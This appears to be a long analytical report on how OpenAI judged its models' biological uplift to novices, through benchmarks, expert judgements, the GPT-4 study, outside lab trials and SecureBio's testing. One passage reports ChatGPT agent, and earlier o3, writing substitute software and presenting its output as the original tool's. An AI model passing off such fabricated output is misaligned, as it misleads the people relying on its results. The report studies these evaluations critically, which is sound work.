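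GPT-5 scored highest, one percentage point ahead of o3, or about one and a half of the 156 questions. OpenAI compares the two models with each other in its commentary, but not with the 36.4%. The narrow gap matters more than that missing comparison, because if GPT-5's score is a reason for concern, o3's is nearly as much of one, and o3 had been on sale since April with a rating below High.

### Attempts and versions

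Some of the differences between the models' and experts' scores come from how OpenAI calculates them. Chart labels in the web version of the o1 card show that OpenAI used three methods. For virology and tacit knowledge, the model answered each question 32 times and OpenAI graded its most common answer. For ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, OpenAI measured how often a single attempt was right. For the long-form questions, it averaged the results of 200 trials.

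Taking the most common of a model's 32 answers usually raises its score, because occasional mistakes drop out. An individual expert's score has no such correction. On tacit knowledge, it is therefore fairer to compare o1 with the expert consensus, which it did not reach, than with the median expert. On ProtocolQA, a single attempt by the model is compared with a consensus of scientists, so the scientists' median is the fairer comparison.

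The models also looked strongest on multiple-choice questions with 32 attempts, and weakest where they had to write an answer in one attempt. The tests also cover different subjects, so the format may not explain the gap. But it could, which is a reason not to describe a model as "better than experts at virology, worse at protocols" from these scores alone.

OpenAI gives margins of error for single-attempt scores but warns that they may be too narrow. It calculates them from how much a model's answers vary when it tries the same questions again, so they leave out most of the uncertainty about whether different questions would have been easier or harder. That uncertainty matters a good deal for tests of 108 or 156 questions. One-point differences, such as o3's lead over the median scientist or GPT-5's lead over o3, are too small to support any conclusion about the High rating.

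### When models passed each baseline

The table lists the main baselines in the order in which models passed them.

| Baseline | Human score | Earliest model known to have passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, one answer per question: average human | 40% | GPT-4o, at about 41% |
| Tacit knowledge: 80th percentile of experts | 63% | GPT-4o, at 66.7% in September 2024 |
| BioLP-Bench: average expert | 38.4% | o3-mini, January 2025 |
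| ProtocolQA: median expert | 42% | o3 (helpful-only, with browsing), at 43% in April 2025; lowered in July |
| ProtocolQA: expert consensus | 54% | None by August 2025 |
| Tacit knowledge: expert consensus | 80% | None by August 2025 |

Most of these baselines don't help date a move from Medium to High. Models passed two of them while OpenAI still rated its best model Low, and never passed the two consensus scores. They briefly passed the ProtocolQA median, then fell back below it. The remaining baseline, for BioLP-Bench, came from graduate students, and that test has a contamination problem.

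Judged by scores alone, OpenAI's models changed much less than its language did between December 2024, when it wrote that its models did not enable non-experts, and the February warning. Models had passed the BioLP-Bench baseline and had started to score at the first stage of the long-form questions. Deep research had the best results so far on tacit knowledge and ProtocolQA, but by small margins or from a low level. The best virology score had risen by three points. OpenAI may have found the direction of all these results more persuasive than any single one, which would fit its reference to "several" tests.

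The same is true of the months between o3 and GPT-5. ChatGPT agent scored higher than o3 on ProtocolQA but not on virology. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on tacit knowledge and one point higher on TroubleshootingBench. From these scores alone, it would be hard to tell which of the three models OpenAI had rated below High.

### The criticism of October 2024

In October 2024 the LessWrong critic argued that a test can support OpenAI's claim about non-experts only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in a real laboratory and the model clearly fails it. A model that fails the easier task presumably couldn't help the novice either.

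OpenAI had reported three tests that bore on laboratory skill, and the critic found that none of them met both conditions.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, slightly above the 79% that human experts had scored with the help of the internet. OpenAI did not make this comparison explicitly. The test was still multiple-choice at the time, and was probably easier than helping with real laboratory work.

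On the tacit knowledge test, o1-preview scored 69.1%, but without a human score nobody could say whether that was a failure. The critic suspected that the model might already match experts, since difficult multiple-choice tests often contain flawed questions that keep even specialists well below 100%. In one popular test, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors.

Cloning Scenarios, a set of 41 questions about planning multi-step experiments with DNA, was the only test with a clear gap. The model scored 39.4%, experts scored 60%, and random guessing would have given 20%. However, this test may well be harder than what a novice needs help with, and it has little to do with work at the bench. The experts had also used specialised software that the model did not have. (Software might not have helped much. When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such tools, it found no clear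 effect on this test.)

The critic concluded that the published results could not show whether o1-preview posed a High biology risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The critic also credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail to make the criticism possible, which is fair, as other companies were publishing much less.

OpenAI had based its claim on the need for hands-on laboratory skill, which it thought its models could not replace. If that is true, a novice would still fail in the lab even with help from a model that answered every written question correctly. The critic's comparison with experts would then be irrelevant, because experts have both knowledge and laboratory skill, and the questions measure only knowledge.

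This argument is reasonable, but OpenAI's treatment of its tests was not entirely consistent with it, since it described the same question sets as an "early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks". If that description is right, near-expert scores are a warning sign about laboratory help, and OpenAI should have explained why it set them aside. The scores can't support the claim about novices if they indicate nothing about laboratory help.

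Later results partly supported both the critic and OpenAI. The critic's suspicion about the tacit knowledge test was right, since o1-preview's 69.1% turned out to be well above the median expert's score and above the 80th percentile. The ProtocolQA results became more favourable to OpenAI's position. Its models scored below the median scientist once it removed the answer options, and in December it could cite a fairly realistic test of laboratory advice on which o1 did worse than people who do the work.

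Even that result doesn't rule out that a model could help a beginner. Someone who could fix almost none of the broken protocols alone might gain a lot from a model that fixes a quarter of them, and could also ask it follow-up questions, which the test doesn't allow. But a beginner couldn't easily tell which fixes were right, and a confident wrong answer could waste weeks of work. Comparing a model with experts can't show which of these effects is stronger.

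To find out, OpenAI would have had to compare novices who had the model with those who did not. It had made this comparison for GPT-4o using written answers to the long-form questions, but it reported no novice scores for any of its troubleshooting tests.

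## What experts and novices could do with the models

OpenAI once published a full comparison of people with a model and people without one. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes an experiment with 100 people to measure how much GPT-4, the company's main model at the time, added to what someone could already find on the internet.

### The GPT-4 study of January 2024

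Half of the participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other half were "student-level", meaning they had taken at least one university biology course. This level of training is close to the "basic training" in the beta framework's definition of High.

OpenAI split each half at random into two groups of 25. One group could use the internet, and the other could use both the internet and GPT-4. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

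This design measures uplift directly. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the people with GPT-4 score higher by more than chance would explain, the model caused the difference.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. Completeness, or how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. The model did not save either group time. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

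The phrase "at most" is stronger than these results justify. OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also thought the conclusion might overstate the results. The lack of statistical significance also depends partly on OpenAI's decision to use a stricter test because it was comparing many scores at once. OpenAI noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without this correction.

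OpenAI itself doubted whether statistical significance was the right test here. The usual methods guard against false alarms, and OpenAI argued that missing a real danger could be much worse.

The students' half of the study matters more for the High threshold than the experts' half, but its evidence is weaker. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version, which sometimes refused. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or, in a few cases, a technical error, and OpenAI saw students spend a fair amount of time trying to get around the model's safety training. Their gain of 0.25 may therefore reflect refusals as much as what GPT-4 could do for a beginner. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw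 strong conclusions from their scores.

OpenAI had hoped to build a "tripwire", a test that would show when a model had become worrying. It was still unsure where to set the threshold after the study, because nobody knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous. As a working standard, it counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the difference wasn't statistically significant.

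OpenAI was also surprised by how much dangerous information the study found was already online. It concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to stop people than a lack of information. This looks like an early form of the argument about hands-on skills that OpenAI made for o1-preview eight months later. The study could not test the idea because all of the tasks were written.

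OpenAI made a similar written comparison for GPT-4o, with both experts and novices, before rating that model Low in August 2024.

### What experts made of o1

For the o1 models, OpenAI mostly asked experts for their judgement. It recruited 46 biologists to compare models' answers to long-form biorisk questions with human experts' answers, and collected thousands of comparisons. The biologists preferred the answers from o1 without safety training 75% of the time for accuracy, 69% for how easy they were to understand and 80% for how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory.

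OpenAI drew the human answers from the three best that experts in the GPT-4o study had written with only the internet to help them.

The most alarming-sounding result, the 80%, comes from biologists who read two texts and judged which looked easier to follow. Nobody carried out the procedures, so a clear procedure with one subtle mistake would score well and fail in the lab. GPT-4o was rated Low, yet the version without safety training was already "competitive with the expert baseline" on all three measures. A model rated Low had also kept up with experts on several of the question tests.

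OpenAI then gave six biologists access to o1 for a week while they answered long-form questions. Its overview of the tests describes this one as a comparison of expert performance with and without the model, but OpenAI published only the biologists' opinions. All six found o1 significantly useful beyond the internet and said that it sped up their searching, and two said it helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online. OpenAI gave no scores for their answers, so readers can't tell whether the answers got better or the biologists just finished sooner.

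The experts also found that o1 sometimes made up details, which a novice would have had more trouble noticing.

None of this undermines the Medium rating, which was about helping experts. Six experts saying that a model helped them is reasonable, if a bit thin, evidence for Medium, but it isn't much evidence for or against High.

### Signature Science and new threats

OpenAI also brought in Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, to test whether a model without safety training could help someone invent a new threat. The firm's experts designed the test scenarios and rated each one on the framework's scale.

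For o1, they worked through 34 chemical or biological threat scenarios and rated 22 Medium and 12 Low. They found the model good at pulling together published research but saw no significant help, beyond existing resources, with designing something both new and workable.

Deep research did better in February 2025. OpenAI reported that the experts saw "a meaningful uplift over o1" in reasoning about new ideas, because the model could connect separate pieces of biological knowledge, while o1 had mainly collected them. Even so, none of the 31 scenarios reached High or Critical, and the model still couldn't give an answer the experts considered both novel and technically feasible.

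For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that the experts rated no scenario Critical. They again found the model good at pulling together published research, but did not see it help significantly more than existing resources with designing new, workable and dangerous threats. OpenAI did not say how many scenarios there were or whether any reached High. It may not have reported on High because, after its framework changed in April 2025, help with new threats counted towards Critical instead of High.

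These exercises are therefore poor evidence of what novices could do with the models. They were about inventing something new, while OpenAI's warning that deep research was "on the cusp" of High was about novices and known threats, so the warning is consistent with its report that none of the 31 scenarios rated High.

Ratings like these also depend on who gives them. In a similar exercise on radiological and nuclear weapons, also for o1, nine specialists held 42 conversations with the model and initially rated four of them High. OpenAI sent only the conversations rated High or above to additional experts, who lowered all four ratings. This review could correct ratings that were too high but not ones that were too low. OpenAI doesn't mention any second review of Signature Science's ratings.

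### What experts expected of novices

Twice in 2025 OpenAI reported what experts thought novices could do with a model.

The first time was in the deep research card. After the Signature Science exercise, OpenAI talked to a different set of experts, who judged that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. This is consistent with the card's warning about novices, because a model could help a capable beginner a lot without *fully* enabling the *average* one.

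The experts based their view on "limited use of the model" and on test results they had seen. To the extent that they relied on those results, their view was a second opinion on OpenAI's existing tests rather than separate evidence.

The sessions with ChatGPT agent in July were more thorough. Seven experts with backgrounds relevant to biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours trying potentially dangerous biological tasks with a helpful-only version, then filled in a survey. They gave it an average rating of about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10 for its success on the tasks they attempted. They found it roughly as good as a specialist on questions of knowledge and troubleshooting. It did worse when it had to operate software by itself, which OpenAI attributed partly to technical glitches and incomplete responses.

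The experts thought the agent would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. It might do days of research in minutes for them. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and the judgement to spot bad advice. The agent's mistakes were serious enough to set back even "semi-experienced actors" by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

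Of the people the experts described, the undergraduate is closest to OpenAI's definition of a novice, and the experts thought the undergraduate would still lack something important. On its own, this points towards a rating below High. But the experts also said the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist, and losing some months would not necessarily stop such a person.

All of these are experts' guesses about novices, and OpenAI doesn't report that any of the seven watched a beginner use the agent. Experts might overestimate what a beginner would get out of the same conversation, because they know what to ask next and recognise wrong answers. They could also underestimate it, because someone with twenty years in a laboratory may have forgotten how much a patient explanation of the basics helps a beginner. It isn't obvious which mistake is more common.

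### No published laboratory trial by July 2025

OpenAI appears not to have published any trial of novices doing laboratory work before it treated ChatGPT agent as High on 17 July 2025. It had published only the written trials for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The cards for o1, deep research and ChatGPT agent each list the biology tests OpenAI ran, and none of those tests measures how novices perform.

The direct measurements came from the period when the models were weakest. By the time OpenAI was warning that its models could soon help novices, it was publishing the models' scores on test questions and expert opinion. In June 2025, it was still investing in laboratory studies with novices. In a post that month, OpenAI said it had also worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, to study AI's role in practical laboratory work, but it gave no results.

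The gap is understandable. For the GPT-4 study, OpenAI had to pay for participants, software and security, and it ran criminal background checks on everyone who took part. It also wanted to keep the number of participants low, because each repeat would expose more people to information about biological threats. Harmless stand-in tasks avoid most of that exposure, but a laboratory trial takes much longer than an afternoon of written questions.

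### The laboratory trial of summer 2025

Researchers outside OpenAI eventually ran such a trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work in Cambridge, Massachusetts (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The trial began on 26 June 2025, three weeks before OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its High rating, and the results came out in February 2026, too late to affect the rating. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

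Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had the same four hours of training in using a model.

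The participants then worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or teacher. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

Before the results were known, the researchers made assumptions about success rates, and a separate survey asked subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for theirs.

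| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with models. The forecasters had expected models to more than double the success rate, and their forecast for the group with models was about five times too high.

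The experts also underestimated novices on one of the three tasks, growing cells. Researchers usually learn this from a mentor, and the trial's designers had expected novices to struggle with it, but more than half of each group succeeded. The trial is a rare check on how well experts predict what novices can do, and the experts were wrong in both directions, which is a good reason to allow a wide margin of error around the expert opinions on deep research and ChatGPT agent.

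### Why the result is not simply zero

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, so the main result is largely inconclusive. Hong and colleagues calculated that even if models had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The group with models did better on most of the other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost the same number (13 and 12), so the bias is probably small.

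Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that someone with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as someone without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with it, but anything from 15 to 52 would be compatible with the data. The researchers estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

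The researchers also divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the 22 steps, more people reached the step with models than without. Models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, without helping many more of them finish.

The participants' records suggest this was because models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got details wrong in the DNA assembly task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the right materials about as often as everyone else. The seven experts described much the same problem when they warned that the agent's errors could waste months.

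How people used the models may explain some of the shortfall. Two-fifths of the people with models never uploaded an image, although much of the work depends on judging things by eye. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

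### Written tasks and practical work

Results were very different for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models from roughly the same period, including o3, were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets with expert scores.

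The bottom of that interval, 2.63, is just above the top of the laboratory trial's interval, 2.62. This is partly a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things, but it gives an idea of how far apart the results are. In mid-2025, models made beginners much better at answering hard biology questions but at most moderately better at doing biology.

Zhang and colleagues' study was small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming problems. A few participants also found some of the published questions online. An effect this large would probably remain despite these limitations, though its exact size might change.

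The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so access alone did not give the novices the full benefit of the models. That may change as people get more practice.

The two trials give some support to both of OpenAI's positions. In September 2024 it said that a lack of hands-on skill held non-experts back, and the laboratory trial fits that quite well, even with better models than o1-preview. In February 2025 it said that the *informational* barriers could soon be much lower, which is what Zhang and colleagues found.

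### What remains undecided

The laboratory trial doesn't establish whether ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 reached the High threshold. For most of the eight weeks, the best OpenAI models available to participants were o3 and others of its generation, and OpenAI rated o3 below High. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and ChatGPT agent is not among the models that Hong and colleagues name. A small effect is roughly what one would expect from models just under the threshold.

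There is also no agreed figure to compare the 1.42 with. High requires "meaningful" help, but the framework doesn't specify whether multiplying the success rate by 1.4, 2 or 5 would qualify. Readers could therefore take the trial as a warning if they think any real increase in the number of capable people is unacceptable, or as reassurance if they wanted to see a large effect.

The average may be the wrong measure, because the worry is about the rare person who is unusually able or stubborn. A trial of 153 volunteers who stop after eight weeks provides little evidence about that person. People with models got further through the steps, so some might have finished with more time, or they might have got stuck at the same difficult points as everyone else.

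In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. The success rates of 5% and 7% therefore don't show how many beginners could complete the whole project alone.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They expect people to get better at using models and point to newer systems built for biology that make fewer of the errors that held their participants back.

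## What SecureBio found in its outside tests

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that had supplied OpenAI's virology questions, tested OpenAI's models in time for the High ratings of summer 2025, unlike the researchers who ran the laboratory trial with novices.

### SecureBio's role and access

SecureBio's AI group writes difficult biology tests and runs them on new models, often before release. Ben Mueller, its executive director, wrote in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post he shared with the group's departing head, Seth Donoughe, that the work began in response to demand from AI companies. The group built its virology test with support from the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, and *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) mentions licensing tests to several leading developers. SecureBio's experts also reviewed OpenAI's analysis of how someone might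 misuse its models in biology. SecureBio therefore wasn't a complete outsider, though these ties don't make its results wrong.

Eight members of SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent by entering questions by hand in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. For GPT-5, they had both an ordinary and a helpful-only version and could send questions to both automatically, which let them repeat each test ten times.

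OpenAI doesn't say how long SecureBio had with either model. The GPT-5 versions are labelled July 13 and July 26, and OpenAI released the model on August 7. If OpenAI produced the versions on those dates, SecureBio had at most 25 days before release with the ordinary one and 12 with the helpful-only one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testing before release sometimes happens under significant time pressure.

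The 2025 results are public only through OpenAI's summaries in its system cards. SecureBio appears not to have published its own report on either model, and Mueller and Donoughe don't discuss the two assessments in their review of the year. SecureBio has since changed its practice. In its current principles for assessing models, it promises to state how long it had access and, where disclosure is appropriate, to publish its own findings alongside the company's so that nobody takes them out of context.

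### The four knowledge tests

SecureBio gave both models the same four knowledge tests, which it described in an April 2026 report on a later model, GPT-5.5. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, some with images, and leaves out openly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has similar questions about pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. In these three tests, the model has to select every correct answer from a list.

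World-Class Biology has 96 questions that call for knowledge only a few specialists have. The model writes its own answers, and SecureBio marks them against a list of points an answer must contain and a list of points it must not.

### ChatGPT agent: better when it had to gather sources

SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed at roughly o3's level, except on tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources, where it did better. SecureBio thought this gave the agent some new abilities that would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

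These results come from 55 questions. SecureBio wanted to know whether the agent could answer questions that o3 could not, so it chose 35 hard questions that o3 usually got wrong. On the three multiple-response tests, it counted a question as hard if o3 had answered it correctly in no more than three of ten runs. The other 20 were control questions, which o3 always got right. At least one human expert had answered each of these questions correctly, so the hard ones were not impossible.

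| Test | Hard questions | Control questions | How ChatGPT agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 15 | 10 | Like o3, it answered the control questions and failed the hard ones |
| Human pathogens | 5 | 5 | Below o3, after the product changed |
| Molecular biology | 5 | 5 | Below o3, after the product changed |
| World-Class Biology | 10 | None | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

The two middle rows are nearly useless as a measure of the agent's ability. During SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently stopped working as an agent. It had been taking many steps to search the web, reason and run code, but it began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell. OpenAI reports the drop but doesn't report repeating the test. The low scores therefore don't show that the agent knew less than o3 about pathogens or molecular biology.

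The ten World-Class Biology questions are therefore the main numerical evidence that the agent was better than o3. SecureBio picked questions that require a thorough literature search, for example because the answer appears in only one publication.

Choosing questions that o3 fails makes almost any other model look good by comparison, even one that is equally able but knows different things. But SecureBio also chose the hard virology questions because o3 failed them, and the agent failed those too. So the selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and the agent's ability to search could plausibly explain the rest.

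Chance could also explain some of the difference, because the agent seems to have tried each question only once. If it had been no better than o3, which averaged 1.5 correct answers out of ten, it would still have scored 4 or more about one time in twenty. If o3's ten runs were a little unlucky and its true average was nearer 2, that chance rises to about one in eight. OpenAI's statement that the agent "significantly outperformed o3" on these questions is true of the scores, but they are fairly weak evidence of a general difference.

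Another problem with the comparison is that OpenAI doesn't say whether o3 could search the web during its ten runs. If it couldn't, the gap mostly measures what a search tool adds, and OpenAI had already tested o3 with browsing in April.

SecureBio also gave the agent three computer-based tasks, and the results ranged from nearly perfect to failure. At one point the agent could not get a piece of software to run, so it wrote a substitute and presented the output as if it came from the original software. SecureBio had seen o3 do this too.

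Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of experience with dangerous human viruses, then spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found its references more accurate than those of earlier models. They could also ask for background, experimental design and practical advice in one request, which earlier models had handled less well. This is the most worrying part of the assessment where novices are concerned, because they might not know how to divide a project into separate questions. But this finding is the impression of two specialists, without a score or a comparison group.

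### GPT-5: about level with o3

SecureBio tested GPT-5 much more systematically, running the complete tests instead of selected questions and comparing the model with o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The table gives the average percentage score over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation, which shows how far a typical run was from the average.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
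|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4 ± 1.7 | 42.0 ± 0.9 | 37.7 ± 1.9 | Not given | 22.6 |
| Virology, text-only questions | 46.0 ± 1.8 | 44.8 ± 3.3 | 40.6 ± 2.5 | 40.4 ± 2.9 | Not given |
| Human pathogens | 53.7 ± 3.2 | 58.3 ± 2.1 | 42.9 ± 2.6 | 46.0 ± 2.2 | 30.8 |
| Molecular biology | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.2 ± 2.1 | 48.2 ± 1.9 | 41.1 ± 1.3 | 32.4 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 44.1 ± 3.3 | 46.6 ± 2.6 | 47.3 ± 3.1 | Not given |

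The ordinary versions of GPT-5 and o3 score about the same on virology and molecular biology. On human pathogens, o3 leads by 4.6 points, and on World-Class Biology, GPT-5 leads by 3.5 points. An average of ten runs is about three times as precise as a single run, so neither gap is likely to be due only to chance variation between runs. But the spreads, like OpenAI's margins of error, don't account for the effect of choosing different questions. On a test of 96 questions, 3.5 points is about three questions.

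Both models did far better than the human experts, although SecureBio had tailored each expert's questions to that person. The experts got fewer than a quarter of the virology questions right. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a separate analysis of 27 models, found that o3 scored twice as well as virologists on the text-only questions. OpenAI gives no expert score for World-Class Biology, but Mueller puts it at under 15%, less than a third of what either model scored.

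SecureBio's other tests of GPT-5 gave similar results. The ordinary version refused every task that required it to act as an agent or write a long design. The helpful-only version did slightly worse than the helpful-only version of o3 on two of these tests, slightly better on one and almost the same on another. SecureBio's staff also questioned it themselves and found it broadly similar to o3.

GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in August 2025, did no better on these biology tests than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April, so OpenAI can't have based the change of rating on a jump in SecureBio's scores. If the scores are a good guide to what a model can do for a novice, either GPT-5 had not reached High or o3 had been about as close to High as GPT-5 was. SecureBio's results don't show which is true, because nobody had set a score on these tests that would count as High. The second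 possibility would also change how many days' notice OpenAI's warnings gave.

### The helpful-only scores

The helpful-only versions mostly scored lower than the ordinary ones, though one would expect them to score at least as high. On human pathogens, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored almost 11 points lower than the ordinary version, and that of o3 scored 12 points lower.

SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these four tests, even from the ordinary versions, so there was little to gain from removing refusals. The training that removes them may also damage some of a model's knowledge, or OpenAI may have spent less effort finishing the versions trained not to refuse. OpenAI doesn't explain the result. Either way, on these tests the ordinary versions are the better guide to the models' ability.

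The largest difference between GPT-5 and o3 in the table is on molecular biology, where the helpful-only version of GPT-5 scored 7 points higher than the helpful-only version of o3. The gap is due to an unusually low score for the helpful-only o3, not an advance by GPT-5, since the ordinary o3 scored higher than both.

### What could hide a real difference

The two models' equal scores don't seem to result from a saturated test or too many flawed questions. In April 2026 SecureBio measured a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 52.0% on virology, 64.7% on human pathogens, 56.2% on molecular biology and 53.2% on World-Class Biology. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68% on World-Class Biology, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. GPT-5 therefore had plenty of room to score higher. The tests could also distinguish between models in 2025, since Grok 4 scored ten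 points below GPT-5 on World-Class Biology.

Donoughe argues that tests written by experts stop measuring anything once models outperform the best scientists, because experts can no longer supply the correct answers. In July 2025, SecureBio could still find questions that a human expert had answered and o3 could not, so the models had not reached that point.

A more serious possibility is that GPT-5 lacked tools in these tests. OpenAI's account of the four GPT-5 tests doesn't mention web browsing, which is where SecureBio had found ChatGPT agent's advantage a few weeks earlier. If GPT-5 was better than o3 at searching and combining sources, tests without a browser would have missed the improvement. But OpenAI's own results offer little support for this, since ChatGPT agent with browsing still had the highest score on ProtocolQA.

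SecureBio may also not have got the best out of GPT-5. It noted that performance on one of its long design tasks varied strongly with the model's setup, and it had little time to try different settings. Later scores show how much such things can matter. On World-Class Biology, SecureBio measured 53.2% for the pre-release GPT-5.5 but reported about 59% for GPT-5.5 in its June report. That six-point difference between two measurements of nominally the same model is bigger than any gap between the ordinary versions of GPT-5 and o3. However, weak preparation could have hidden a real lead for GPT-5 only if it hurt GPT-5 more than o3. That isn't impossible, since SecureBio had known o3 for longer.

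The tests may measure the wrong thing. They record only how often a model is right, and a novice also needs it not to be confidently wrong. In OpenAI's tests of general factual questions, GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. If it had a similar advantage over o3 on laboratory questions, a beginner could have relied on it more safely, even if it answered the same share of SecureBio's questions correctly. That would address the weakness experts had warned about in ChatGPT agent.

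OpenAI didn't publish a comparison of this kind for biology, and SecureBio's staff did not report noticing a difference when they questioned GPT-5 by hand. They did notice one in GPT-5.5, whose answers, unlike o3's, openly indicated uncertainty. Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how scores on tests like theirs translate into real-world risk.

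## Why ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were treated as High

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, and treated both as High in biology and chemistry. In each system card, it wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-5's scores from SecureBio were about the same as o3's, so they can't explain the change. In the cards, OpenAI gave a different reason for treating each product as High.

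### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small gains

ChatGPT agent is in the same model family as o3. It combines deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI tool that operates a web browser, and can also run code. OpenAI called it an "incremental improvement" on earlier models that were "already on the cusp" of High. The company wrote that each recent gain might look minor alone, but together "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold".

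The framework compares every model with the tools of 2021. If a company compared each new model only with the last one, it might never find a release that looked dangerous, even if the tenth model were far more capable than the first. But to make the comparison with 2021, OpenAI would have to measure how much a novice gains from the model in total, and it had published no comparison of novices with and without a model since GPT-4o.

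In July, OpenAI wrote that small steps "can" carry a model over the High threshold, not that they had. Without a figure for the steps' total, this argument doesn't show which step crosses the threshold. It would have applied equally in April to o3, which was itself one of the small steps. OpenAI rated o3 below High, although it had already described its models as on the cusp.

ChatGPT agent differed from o3 partly in its ability to gather and combine sources. SecureBio also found that the agent could reduce some of the practical difficulties facing someone with bad intentions. This is a reason to treat the agent, but not o3, as High, although the supporting numbers came from ten questions. OpenAI doesn't mention the finding in the paragraph explaining the rating.

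The state of OpenAI's safeguards probably mattered too. In June, OpenAI was still improving them on o3. By July, it had a full set of safeguards for a High model, so it could give a model that rating without holding back the product. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason, but it would explain why the same argument led to a different rating three months later.

### GPT-5 and "organizational readiness"

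GPT-5 was the next small step, but OpenAI did not repeat the argument about accumulation. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to help novices in this way. It treated GPT-5 as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might make the model more capable.

OpenAI's use of "remains" put GPT-5 in the same position as deep research in February and o3 in April, so by its own account GPT-5 was still short of the threshold more than five months after the first warning. OpenAI had started treating models in that position as High.

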